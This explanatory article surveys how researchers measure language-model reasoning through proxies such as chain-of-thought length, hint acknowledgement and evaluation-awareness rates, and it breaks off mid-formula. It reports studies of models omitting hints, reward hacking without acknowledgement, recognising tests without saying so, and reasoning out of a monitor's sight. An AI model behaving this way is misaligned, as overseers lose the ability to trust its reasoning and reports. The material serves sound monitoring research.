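# Interpreting partial behavioural proxies for the internal reasoning of language models

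## What can be observed of a model's reasoning

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, and the strongest models now write out long working before they answer. Researchers, companies and regulators want to know how a model arrives at an answer, such as how much work went into it or whether a hint in the question influenced it. Nobody can observe this directly, so people record something related, such as the length of the working, as a proxy for the property they want to measure, such as reasoning effort. The unobserved property is called the construct. How much a proxy can reveal about its construct depends a good deal on how the model produces text.

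### Tokens and hidden states

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such runs, called forward passes.

Within a pass, the text goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for every token, which is a vector of typically several thousand numbers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a layer builds a token's hidden state from what the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It returns to the lower layers only through the token that the top layer produces,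 which enters the bottom layer on the next pass.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this layout, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that in a model with, say, 60 layers, a calculation that needs more than 60 layer-steps in a row, each using the result of the last, has to pass some intermediate result through the written text. But each token can carry only a little information. Choosing one token out of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while the hidden state behind that choice holds thousands of numbers.

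### The chain of thought as report and as work

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) includes a question that asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. A model can reply "80" immediately, or it can first write that tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6. The text before the answer is called the chain of thought (CoT). Once the model has written "74", that number is part of the input, and every later forward pass can use it from the lowest layer up, much as a person doing long multiplication uses the digits already on the paper. The CoT is therefore both output and input, and it can contribute to the computation that it appears to report.

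Developers train reasoning models to write such text at length, usually through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to final answers that scored well. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers don't usually grade the CoT during this phase. This removes one source of pressure to produce a CoT that looks good, but it also means that nothing in the training requires the CoT to be complete.

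Brauer and colleagues show that a model can work through a problem without writing any meaningful text. They put filler, such as a row of dots or a counting sequence, between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 got 31% right when it had to answer at once and 61% with filler. On sums like the tungsten one, the gain was slight, from 21% to 24%. The hidden states at the filler positions contained the missing working. In a sum, the first number was readable early in the filler, the second later, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers were still readable but the total was absent. The team then transplanted the stored internal values at the filler positions from one question into another. On a simpler task, with 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer outright in 13% of pairs,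 so the content at those positions affects the answer.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) explains that filler tokens such as dots give a transformer more room to compute in parallel, which can work as well as a chain of thought on certain tasks. But unlike written reasoning, dots carry no results back to the bottom layer, so they don't increase the number of steps the model can take in sequence.

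Even when a model needs its CoT to reach an answer, the CoT can leave out factors that influenced that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without a CoT. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the CoTs almost never mentioned either. The researchers suggest that a model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can factor in the patient's age in a single pass at the end.

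A longer CoT changes the words, the path of the hidden states and the amount of computation all at once. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that most experiments let all three vary together, so a gain in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them. Wang would make hidden states the default object of study, but accepts that the case for studying the text is stronger in tasks where the answer is forced to depend on explicit steps.

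### Five behavioural proxies

Most studies that assess a model's reasoning from its behaviour use one of the following measures. The "judge" in the table is usually a second language model that reads the transcripts.

| Proxy | What researchers record | What they take it to show | One thing it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT length | The number of tokens before the final answer | Reasoning effort | The point at which the answer was already settled |
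| Acknowledgement of a hint | Whether the text mentions a planted hint that changed the answer | Faithfulness: how far the CoT reflects what produced the answer | Influences that nobody planted |
| Self-report | The model's reply to a question about itself or its earlier answer | What went on in the earlier run | The question is new input, and the reply comes from a new computation |
| Accuracy without CoT | The share of problems solved with no written reasoning | No-CoT capability: how much the model can work out unseen | Whether the model works unseen when it is free to write |
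| Stated suspicion of being tested | The share of CoTs in which a judge finds a remark about being in a test | Recognition of tests | Recognition that never reaches the text |

The size of these gaps varies with the task. For reasoning length, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping a model's reasoning as soon as its hidden states pointed firmly to an answer. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on a general-knowledge test, with similar accuracy, and 30% on graduate-level science questions. A token count would overstate the effort on both, but by much more on the easier general-knowledge questions, so it is a poor way to compare effort between them.

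Whether a monitor can see that a model acknowledged a misleading hint depends on which text the monitor reads. Reasoning models produce a CoT and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor with only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the CoT acknowledged the hint. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it.

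Two proxies for the same construct can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on two successive Claude models. When testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who saw only the rates of unprompted remarks might conclude that the newer model recognises fewer tests. The rates from direct questioning are also inconclusive, because the question itself may prompt the recognition. It is safest to treat the rate of unprompted remarks as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test.

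Accuracy without CoT depends heavily on the set-up, even though it looks like the cleanest of the five measures. In the filler result, DeepSeek V3 scores either 31% or 61% on the same equations, depending on whether filler is used. The measure has drawn attention because scores are climbing. AISI estimates that the hardest problems OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves without written working would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

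### Probes, correlation and AUROC

Researchers who have a model's weights can look beyond its text by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from the model's hidden states. They run the model on many inputs, save the hidden states, label each run with the property of interest, fit the probe on some of the runs and test it on the rest. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned constant *b*, and converts the sum to a probability: *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

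Information can be present in a model's hidden states even when a probe fails to find it. Boppana and colleagues tried to predict a model's final choice among four options from a partial CoT. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but a probe that pooled the hidden states of many tokens succeeded, often long before the text revealed the choice. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information that the probe reads.

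Hidden states also come without labels that show whether an interpretation of them is correct. Donnelly and colleagues created such a label by training a model to add a special symbol to its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its CoT. None of the ten linear probes or two other families of methods they tried on the hidden states recovered the symbol reliably.

Studies throughout this literature report two statistics, the correlation *r* and its square. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a model writes 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens on four problems whose textbook solutions take 2, 3, 3 and 6 steps. Each problem's length and number of steps differ from their averages, and the products of these two differences add up to 600. Dividing 600 by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared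 differences, √(50,000 × 9) ≈ 671, gives *r* ≈ 0.89. Its square, 0.80, is the share of the variation in steps that a straight line based on length accounts for, but neither statistic is evidence of why length and steps are related.

AUROC applies when the outcome is yes or no. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Take four transcripts. The hint changed the answer in two of them, and a probe scores these 0.9 and 0.4. It made no difference in the other two, which score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a positive with a negative:

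- 0.9 against 0.6: right order
- 0.9 against 0.2: right order
- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.2: right order

Three of the four pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tie would count as half. AUROC depends only on the ranking and is the same for any cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less helpful for choosing a cut-off. Flagging every score above 0.5 classifies two of these four transcripts correctly, no better than tossing a coin, while a cut-off of 0.3 classifies three correctly.

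### Why people rely on proxies

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and save its hidden states, but outsiders cannot do this with the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Often they cannot read the raw CoT either, because a provider may withhold it or show only a summary. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) regard some reasons for withholding it as legitimate: competitors could train their own models on the text, and a CoT sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They want developers to give vetted third parties access to the raw text. Outsiders who have only a summary can count its tokens or look for acknowledgements in it, but they are then measuring the summary rather than the raw CoT.

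Companies now let models act for long periods with little supervision. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one model is typically set to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. This depends on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

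The best-known argument for CoT monitoring is a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They give two reasons why reading a CoT might reveal an intention to misbehave. The first, necessity, is that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use the text as working memory, and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought". The second, propensity, is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Necessity is the stronger reason, because further training can remove a tendency. They say that they cannot tell how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far, and that the usual faithfulness tests do not separate the two.

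Much of the paper is about how the hope could fail. More reinforcement learning could make the text less readable as English. Grading the CoT directly, even for a good purpose such as keeping it short or inoffensive, could make it a worse record of how the model decides. New architectures could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing any of them down. The paper also warns that a harmless-looking CoT is weak evidence that the model is safe when the task does not require written reasoning. By September 2026 some of the paper's authors were debating in public how much of its reasoning GPT-6 Astra still does in visible text, as Constantin reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

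Davies and Bearman list five conditions for chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring to be useful: (1) the CoT must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, (2) it must be readable, (3) it must reflect the actual computation, (4) a monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour from it, and (5) reading it must add something to watching the model's actions alone. Accuracy without CoT gives evidence about the first condition and acknowledgement of hints about the third, but a good result on either leaves the other conditions untested. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call their own two measures, one of which is no-CoT capability, "imperfect proxies".

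Drawing a conclusion about reasoning from a proxy takes several checks, in order. The first is to specify the claim, because a measure can be sound for one construct and useless for another. The second is to check that judges agree on the labels, since later analysis can't fix inconsistent scoring. The third is to add controls, especially for response length and problem difficulty, and see how much of the signal remains. Any remaining signal then has to improve on what a reader could predict without it, for instance from the text alone when the claim concerns hidden states. These checks provide only correlational evidence, so the next step is to intervene on the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Generalising to the whole model comes last.

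## Stating what the measure is meant to show

Suppose a multiple-choice question opens with the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". A model that picks C without this line now picks B, and its chain of thought argues for B without mentioning the professor. Someone reading the transcript might conclude that the model registered the hint, that it relied on the hint, that its chain of thought leaves out the real reason, or that the written argument had no influence on the answer. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

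### Four claims about one hint

The weakest claim is that information about the hint is present inside the model. Probes can test this, and so can the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary, using the step that the model normally applies after its last layer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used the logit lens on small models whose CoTs contained none of the hint's words. Words from the hint still ranked among the top five at some positions, often near the word "answer", after "however", or at the start of a numbered step. Because the researchers searched for such positions, their results show that these exist but not how common they are. A trace of the hint is also unsurprising, since the hint is in the prompt and the model can draw on it when processing every later token, and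 the trace may have no effect on the answer.

Finding out whether the model uses the information requires an experiment. The usual one is to ask the same question with and without the hint and compare the answers. If the model uses the hint, the hidden states must contain it in some form, because the hint can only affect the answer through them. But a change in the answer is not evidence of what the chain of thought will contain.

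Reading a CoT is enough to tell whether it reports the hint. But a model can report a hint without using it, for instance by writing that a professor suggested B and then giving reasons to prefer C. Zaman and Srivastava therefore told their judge to count a CoT only if it stated that the hint had influenced the answer, though even a clear statement of that kind could be false.

The most demanding claim is that the text carries the computation, meaning that the answer depends on what the model wrote. To test this, researchers alter or replace the CoT and see whether the answer changes. A CoT can carry the computation and still omit an influence, as the CoTs in Bürger and colleagues' medical study did with the patient's sex. Conversely, if the model settles on B before it starts to write, it can accurately report the professor's influence in a CoT that doesn't affect the answer.

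None of this evidence shows whether a model intended to leave out the hint, so an omission alone is not enough to support the claim that the model "hid" it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a score measures what its users take it to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for traits such as anxiety, which have no outside standard to check a test against. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. Other correlations can help decide between these explanations. The test correlates 0.45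 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety explanation. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which doesn't fit the ambition explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predictions a nomological network. It links constructs to observations and to each other, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in the web. When a predicted correlation fails to appear, either test may be faulty or the construct may be misconceived, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. People who start from different networks will also interpret the same evidence differently. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and a colleague includes repressed hostility, proof that a test picks up repressed hostility will make the colleague trust it more as a measure of aggressiveness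 and the first psychologist trust it less. Researchers also differ over what "faithfulness" means. Some mean that the text names whatever influenced the answer, and others mean that the text affects the answer.

The 1955 paper also shows how to put rough limits on validity. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower limit on the relevant share. These limits put the relevant share between 36% and 84%, which is still a wide range.

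Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence in the anxiety example. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of other constructs. Their matrix, described in Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, compares two or more constructs, each measured by two or more methods. For example, researchers might score a model's effort and its reliance on hints in two ways, by having a judge read the CoT and by having the model rate itself afterwards. If the judge's scores for effort and reliance correlate at 0.6, but the judge's and the model's scores for effort correlate at only 0.2, the judge's effort scores probably reveal more about the judge than about effort.

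Language model evaluation provides an example of missing discriminant evidence. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined statistical models meant to extract separate capabilities from benchmark scores, and found that what they extract is often a proxy for the language model's size.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, thought that this whole tradition put too much weight on correlation. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A test could match every correlation in the network and still fail this standard. They therefore held that validation should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score.

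*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that Borsboom's causal account is too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for adding numbers and representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom might therefore have to stop talking about measuring reasoning, which Freiesleben finds too restrictive. Freiesleben instead proposes drawing up the nomological network first, starting from established theories of human abilities, and then designing benchmarks. Borsboom had objected that networks in psychology rarely identify a construct unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that researchers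 can get more data from a language model because they can easily give it many more tests than they could give one person, but accepts that a network borrowed from human psychology may be wrong for language models.

The dispute matters less for narrow constructs. An experimenter can test whether the professor's remark caused the switch from C to B by inserting and removing the remark, which requires no theory of reasoning, so the causal account suits that question well. Reasoning effort can't be inserted and removed in this way, so anyone who uses CoT length to measure it has to rely on a network of predictions, for example that length rises with the number of steps a problem requires and does not depend on how verbose the model is.

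Benchmark designers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, though it was enough for designers to suggest that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's own figures are uncertain, because agreement between reviewers on the 46 articles reviewed twice averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

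### The hint experiment

The experiment with the professor goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert or a telltale pattern in the worked examples. These features shifted models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

The procedure has since become fairly standard:

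1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the questions on which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the remaining CoTs acknowledge the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava gave gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, 2,376 easy science questions with the professor hint. The answer switched to the hinted option on 1,427 questions, and the CoT acknowledged the hint on 246 of these, or 17%. The calculation excludes the other 949 questions. When the researchers put the hint into XML metadata instead, the answer switched on 2,282 questions and the CoT acknowledged the hint on 10. When they marked the suggested option with black squares, the answer switched on only 69 questions and the CoT never acknowledged the hint. Each rate covers a different set of questions, because it includes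 only those where the answer switched with that hint. Models also usually draw their tokens at random, so some answers would have switched on a second attempt without any hint, and in those cases there is nothing to acknowledge.

Anthropic's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the procedure to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, the researchers inserted six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern, metadata and information the model should not have had. Claude acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. CoTs that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. Training with rewards for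 correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. The researchers also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by a route its developers did not intend. The models used the hints more as training went on, but acknowledged them in under 2% of cases.

The 25% measures how often the CoT acknowledged a hint when a switch in Claude's answer was evidence that the hint had influenced it. It doesn't show that "Claude's reasoning is 25% faithful", because the experiment leaves out all questions where the hint didn't change the answer and all influences other than the planted hints. It also doesn't test whether Claude relied on the CoT to compute its answer.

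Later results make it even harder to treat the rate as a fixed property of a model. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The lowest rate for any type of hint was 35.5%. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A single model's rates should not differ this much if acknowledgement measures a general tendency to report influences. Scorers also disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement, which adds to the spread.

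Comparisons between models under the same conditions are more reliable. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models acknowledge cues significantly more often than other models, across several types of cue and after adjusting for false positives. The evidence supports the conclusion that reasoning models report planted cues more often, which is narrower than the paper's claim that they "have more faithful reasoning".

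The experiment works only on models that follow the hints, and some no longer do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore such hints, and that Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measure still works on many open-weight models. In Young's study, hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs that contained a hint.

### Omission as incompleteness

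Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a CoT unfaithful just because it omits the hint. A transformer spreads its computation over many layers and positions, while a CoT is a short sequence of sentences, so it has to compress that computation and leave parts out. It may therefore be incomplete even though everything in it matches how the model reached its answer.

To support this, they ran two other faithfulness tests on the CoTs that failed to acknowledge a hint. Filler Tokens replaces the whole CoT with "..." and counts the CoT as faithful if the answer changes. Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning Steps (FUR) trains the model to forget one step of the CoT at a time, and counts the CoT as faithful if forgetting any step changes the model's answer without a CoT. FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its CoT. The table shows results for two models on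 the 2,376 science questions, and its FUR column covers only the CoTs to which FUR applies.

| Model and hint | Answers switched | No acknowledgement | Faithful by Filler Tokens | Faithful by FUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it, professor | 1,427 | 1,181 | 45% | 34% |
| gemma-3-4b-it, metadata | 2,282 | 2,272 | 19% | 29% |
| gemma-3-4b-it, black squares | 69 | 69 | 49% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 161 | 158 | 39% | 65% |
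| Llama-3.2-3B, metadata | 160 | 160 | 48% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, black squares | 95 | 95 | 61% | 97% |

The tests give clearly different results, but this doesn't show that the hint experiment's results for these CoTs were wrong. Filler Tokens measures whether the answer depends on the CoT's text. Suppose a model chooses B because the professor said B, but its CoT invents a scientific argument for B. The CoT can pass, since the model may drop B when the argument is removed, yet it is still a poor account of why the model chose B. FUR's results also depend on its settings. For gemma-3-4b-it on held-out science questions, roughly tripling the learning rate used for the forgetting raised the share of CoTs counted as faithful from 10% to 80%.

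Their second line of evidence is a measure called faithful@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of *k* CoTs acknowledges the hint. They sample 128 answers to each question. If *n* of these switch to the hinted option and *c* of those *n* acknowledge the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They average the result over the questions. The idea is that if an omission is a matter of compression, further samples should sooner or later include the hint, whereas a truly unfaithful model would go on omitting it. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, and the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, extra samples made little difference.

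These curves are weaker evidence than they look. If 4 of the 40 CoTs sampled for a question acknowledge the hint (*n* = 40, *c* = 4), a single CoT acknowledges it 10% of the time, but faithful@16 is already 0.88. Acknowledgement that occurs at random from run to run can therefore produce a steady rise, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a rise does not fit random acknowledgement. They also argue that if acknowledgement were random, the curves for all the hints should grow in a similar way, but a low enough starting rate produces a nearly flat curve. If one CoT in a thousand acknowledges the hint, the chance of finding an acknowledgement among 16 is only 1.6%. Different starting rates alone could explain a steep curve for the professor hint and a flat one for the metadata hint.

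Their abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to "tight token limits", but the experiment increased the number of samples, not their length. Anthropic found that the CoTs without an acknowledgement were longer, which is evidence against a simple shortage of space as the explanation. Anyone who monitors a deployed model usually has one CoT to read, so the relevant rate for them is the one at *k* = 1.

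The mediation analysis is their best evidence. It separates the effect that a hint has directly from the effect that passes through the CoT. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The researchers combine prompts and CoTs from different runs:

- direct effect = *p*(hint, original CoT) − *p*(no hint, original CoT)
- indirect effect = *p*(no hint, CoT written under the hint) − *p*(no hint, original CoT)

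Suppose *p* is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the CoT that the model wrote under the hint, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only that CoT. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the CoTs didn't acknowledge the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint and smaller for the black squares hint.

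So a CoT can pass on the influence of a hint that does not appear in it, which shows that at least some CoTs affect the model's answer. But someone who reads the CoT to learn why the model answered as it did sees only an argument that moves the model towards B, and cannot tell that the professor's remark shaped that argument.

Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all CoTs are faithful, but they argue, correctly, that failing to mention a hint does not prove a CoT unfaithful. However, the hint experiment is not well suited to finding CoTs that are accurate but incomplete. On easy questions the model usually has the right answer without the hint, so a hint towards another option is usually wrong, and a CoT that defends the wrong option has other faults besides leaving out the hint.

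### When an omission matters

An omission from a chain of thought is a fault when it misleads readers about how the model will behave in another case that matters to them. Omission is not a fault in itself, because no text could list everything that influenced an answer. For example, readers don't need a chain of thought that works out 17 × 24 to explain where 7 × 4 = 28 came from.

Suppose a prompt contains a leaked answer key, and the model writes a correct derivation that ends at the key's answer but does not mention the key. The omission does not matter to a teacher who only wants a correct solution to hand out. But an examiner who wants to know whether the model can solve such problems will expect it to solve the next one without a key, and may be wrong. A study that counts omissions should therefore specify which reader's purpose the text is meant to serve.

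*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma where a car kills four men if it continues straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The numbers were equal, as the model said, but anyone who believed its first explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly. The researchers took only one answer per prompt, so a model whose answers vary between runs could have produced this pair by chance, and it would take repeated runs to be sure that gender was the reason.

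This suggests testing any omission by changing the factor that the text left out, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and checking whether someone who had read the text would have predicted the model's new answer.

### Predicting behaviour from explanations

Mayne and colleagues turn this idea into a general measure that needs no planted hint. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first model will answer for the new patient. It guesses once knowing only the first model's original answer and once with the explanation as well. The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation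 delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 33%. A value of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they make the predictor less accurate.

The team tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with NSG between 11% and 37%. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the gap to 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have reached 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In a task about predicting people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made such failures more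 likely, while changes to sex, race or age did not. Most of the failures therefore look like difficulty in explaining a complicated judgement rather than attempts to cover up a bias.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful? (2024)* raises an older objection to this kind of test, that observers may predict a model's behaviour from their own knowledge of the world without relying on the explanation. Mayne and colleagues respond by subtracting the accuracy that predictors achieve without the explanation, and by keeping new questions close to the original case. In their example of a question that is not close enough, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the explanation doesn't help, because the predictor has to know what the model believes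 about dollar bills.

A predictor might also benefit from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To check this, the researchers swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but the borrowed ones gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Models' explanations of their answers do seem to contain some self-knowledge, but most of the predictive value in this test is available from a different model that had no access to how the first one reached its answer. An NSG of 36% is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the process inside the model.

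NSG also doesn't measure whether the model relied on the text to compute its answer, and Mayne and colleagues leave that question out on purpose. They expect models to do more and more of their reasoning in a single forward pass and often explain it afterwards, and they want a measure that still works when this happens. Like the hint experiment, NSG gives an average that can hide large differences. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, so a model whose explanations are useful in a clinic may still explain its ethical choices poorly.

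## Checking the scoring and the agreement between measures

Young used one judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, to obtain the reported acknowledgement rates of 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 open-weight models. Such rates depend on the scorer as well as the model. To measure the scorer's effect, Young scored the same transcripts in three ways in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026).

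### Three scorers on the same transcripts

Young's hint experiment used 498 multiple-choice questions, and the comparison covers five of its six types of hint: a professor's opinion (sycophancy), an answer the model supposedly gave earlier (consistency), an answer key in the metadata, a remark about what the automated grader expects, and a stolen answer key (unethical). For each of the 10,276 answers that switched, the scorers judged whether the CoT acknowledged the hint as a factor.

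The simplest scorer is a list of regular expressions (regex), text patterns such as "professor" followed by "said" or "believes". Any match counts as an acknowledgement. The pipeline scorer starts with the same patterns, then passes the CoTs without a match to three language models, which decide by majority. A further scorer, Claude Sonnet 4, judges every CoT itself.

The regex scorer gave an overall rate of 74.4%, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. These differences are much larger than the sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals for the pipeline and Sonnet are both less than two points wide.

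The order of the models changes too. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth under the pipeline to third under Sonnet. The other ten models move by three places at most. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. In the companion study of the same data, Young wrote that relative rankings "remain stable" across the two scorers, but the scorers disagree about whether Qwen or OLMo ranks higher.

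Even with a single scorer, a model's rank depends on how the researcher combines the cases. Sonnet accepted 96.4% of Qwen's CoTs for the grader hint but only 24.2% for the professor hint. Pooling all the cases puts Qwen seventh, while giving the five hint types equal weight puts it third.

### Agreement beyond chance

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. The "only" columns count the CoTs that one scorer accepted and the other rejected.

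| Hint | Cases | Pipeline rate | Sonnet rate | Only pipeline accepts | Only Sonnet accepts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97% | 54% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 69% | 36% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60% | 70% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 81% | 78% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88% | 79% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 83% | 70% | 2,046 | 722 | 0.28 |

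Two measures can have similar rates but disagree on many individual cases, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. For the grader hint, the rates are only 2.9 points apart, but the verdicts differ in 543 of 2,829 cases (19%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance, given how often each one accepts. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

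κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

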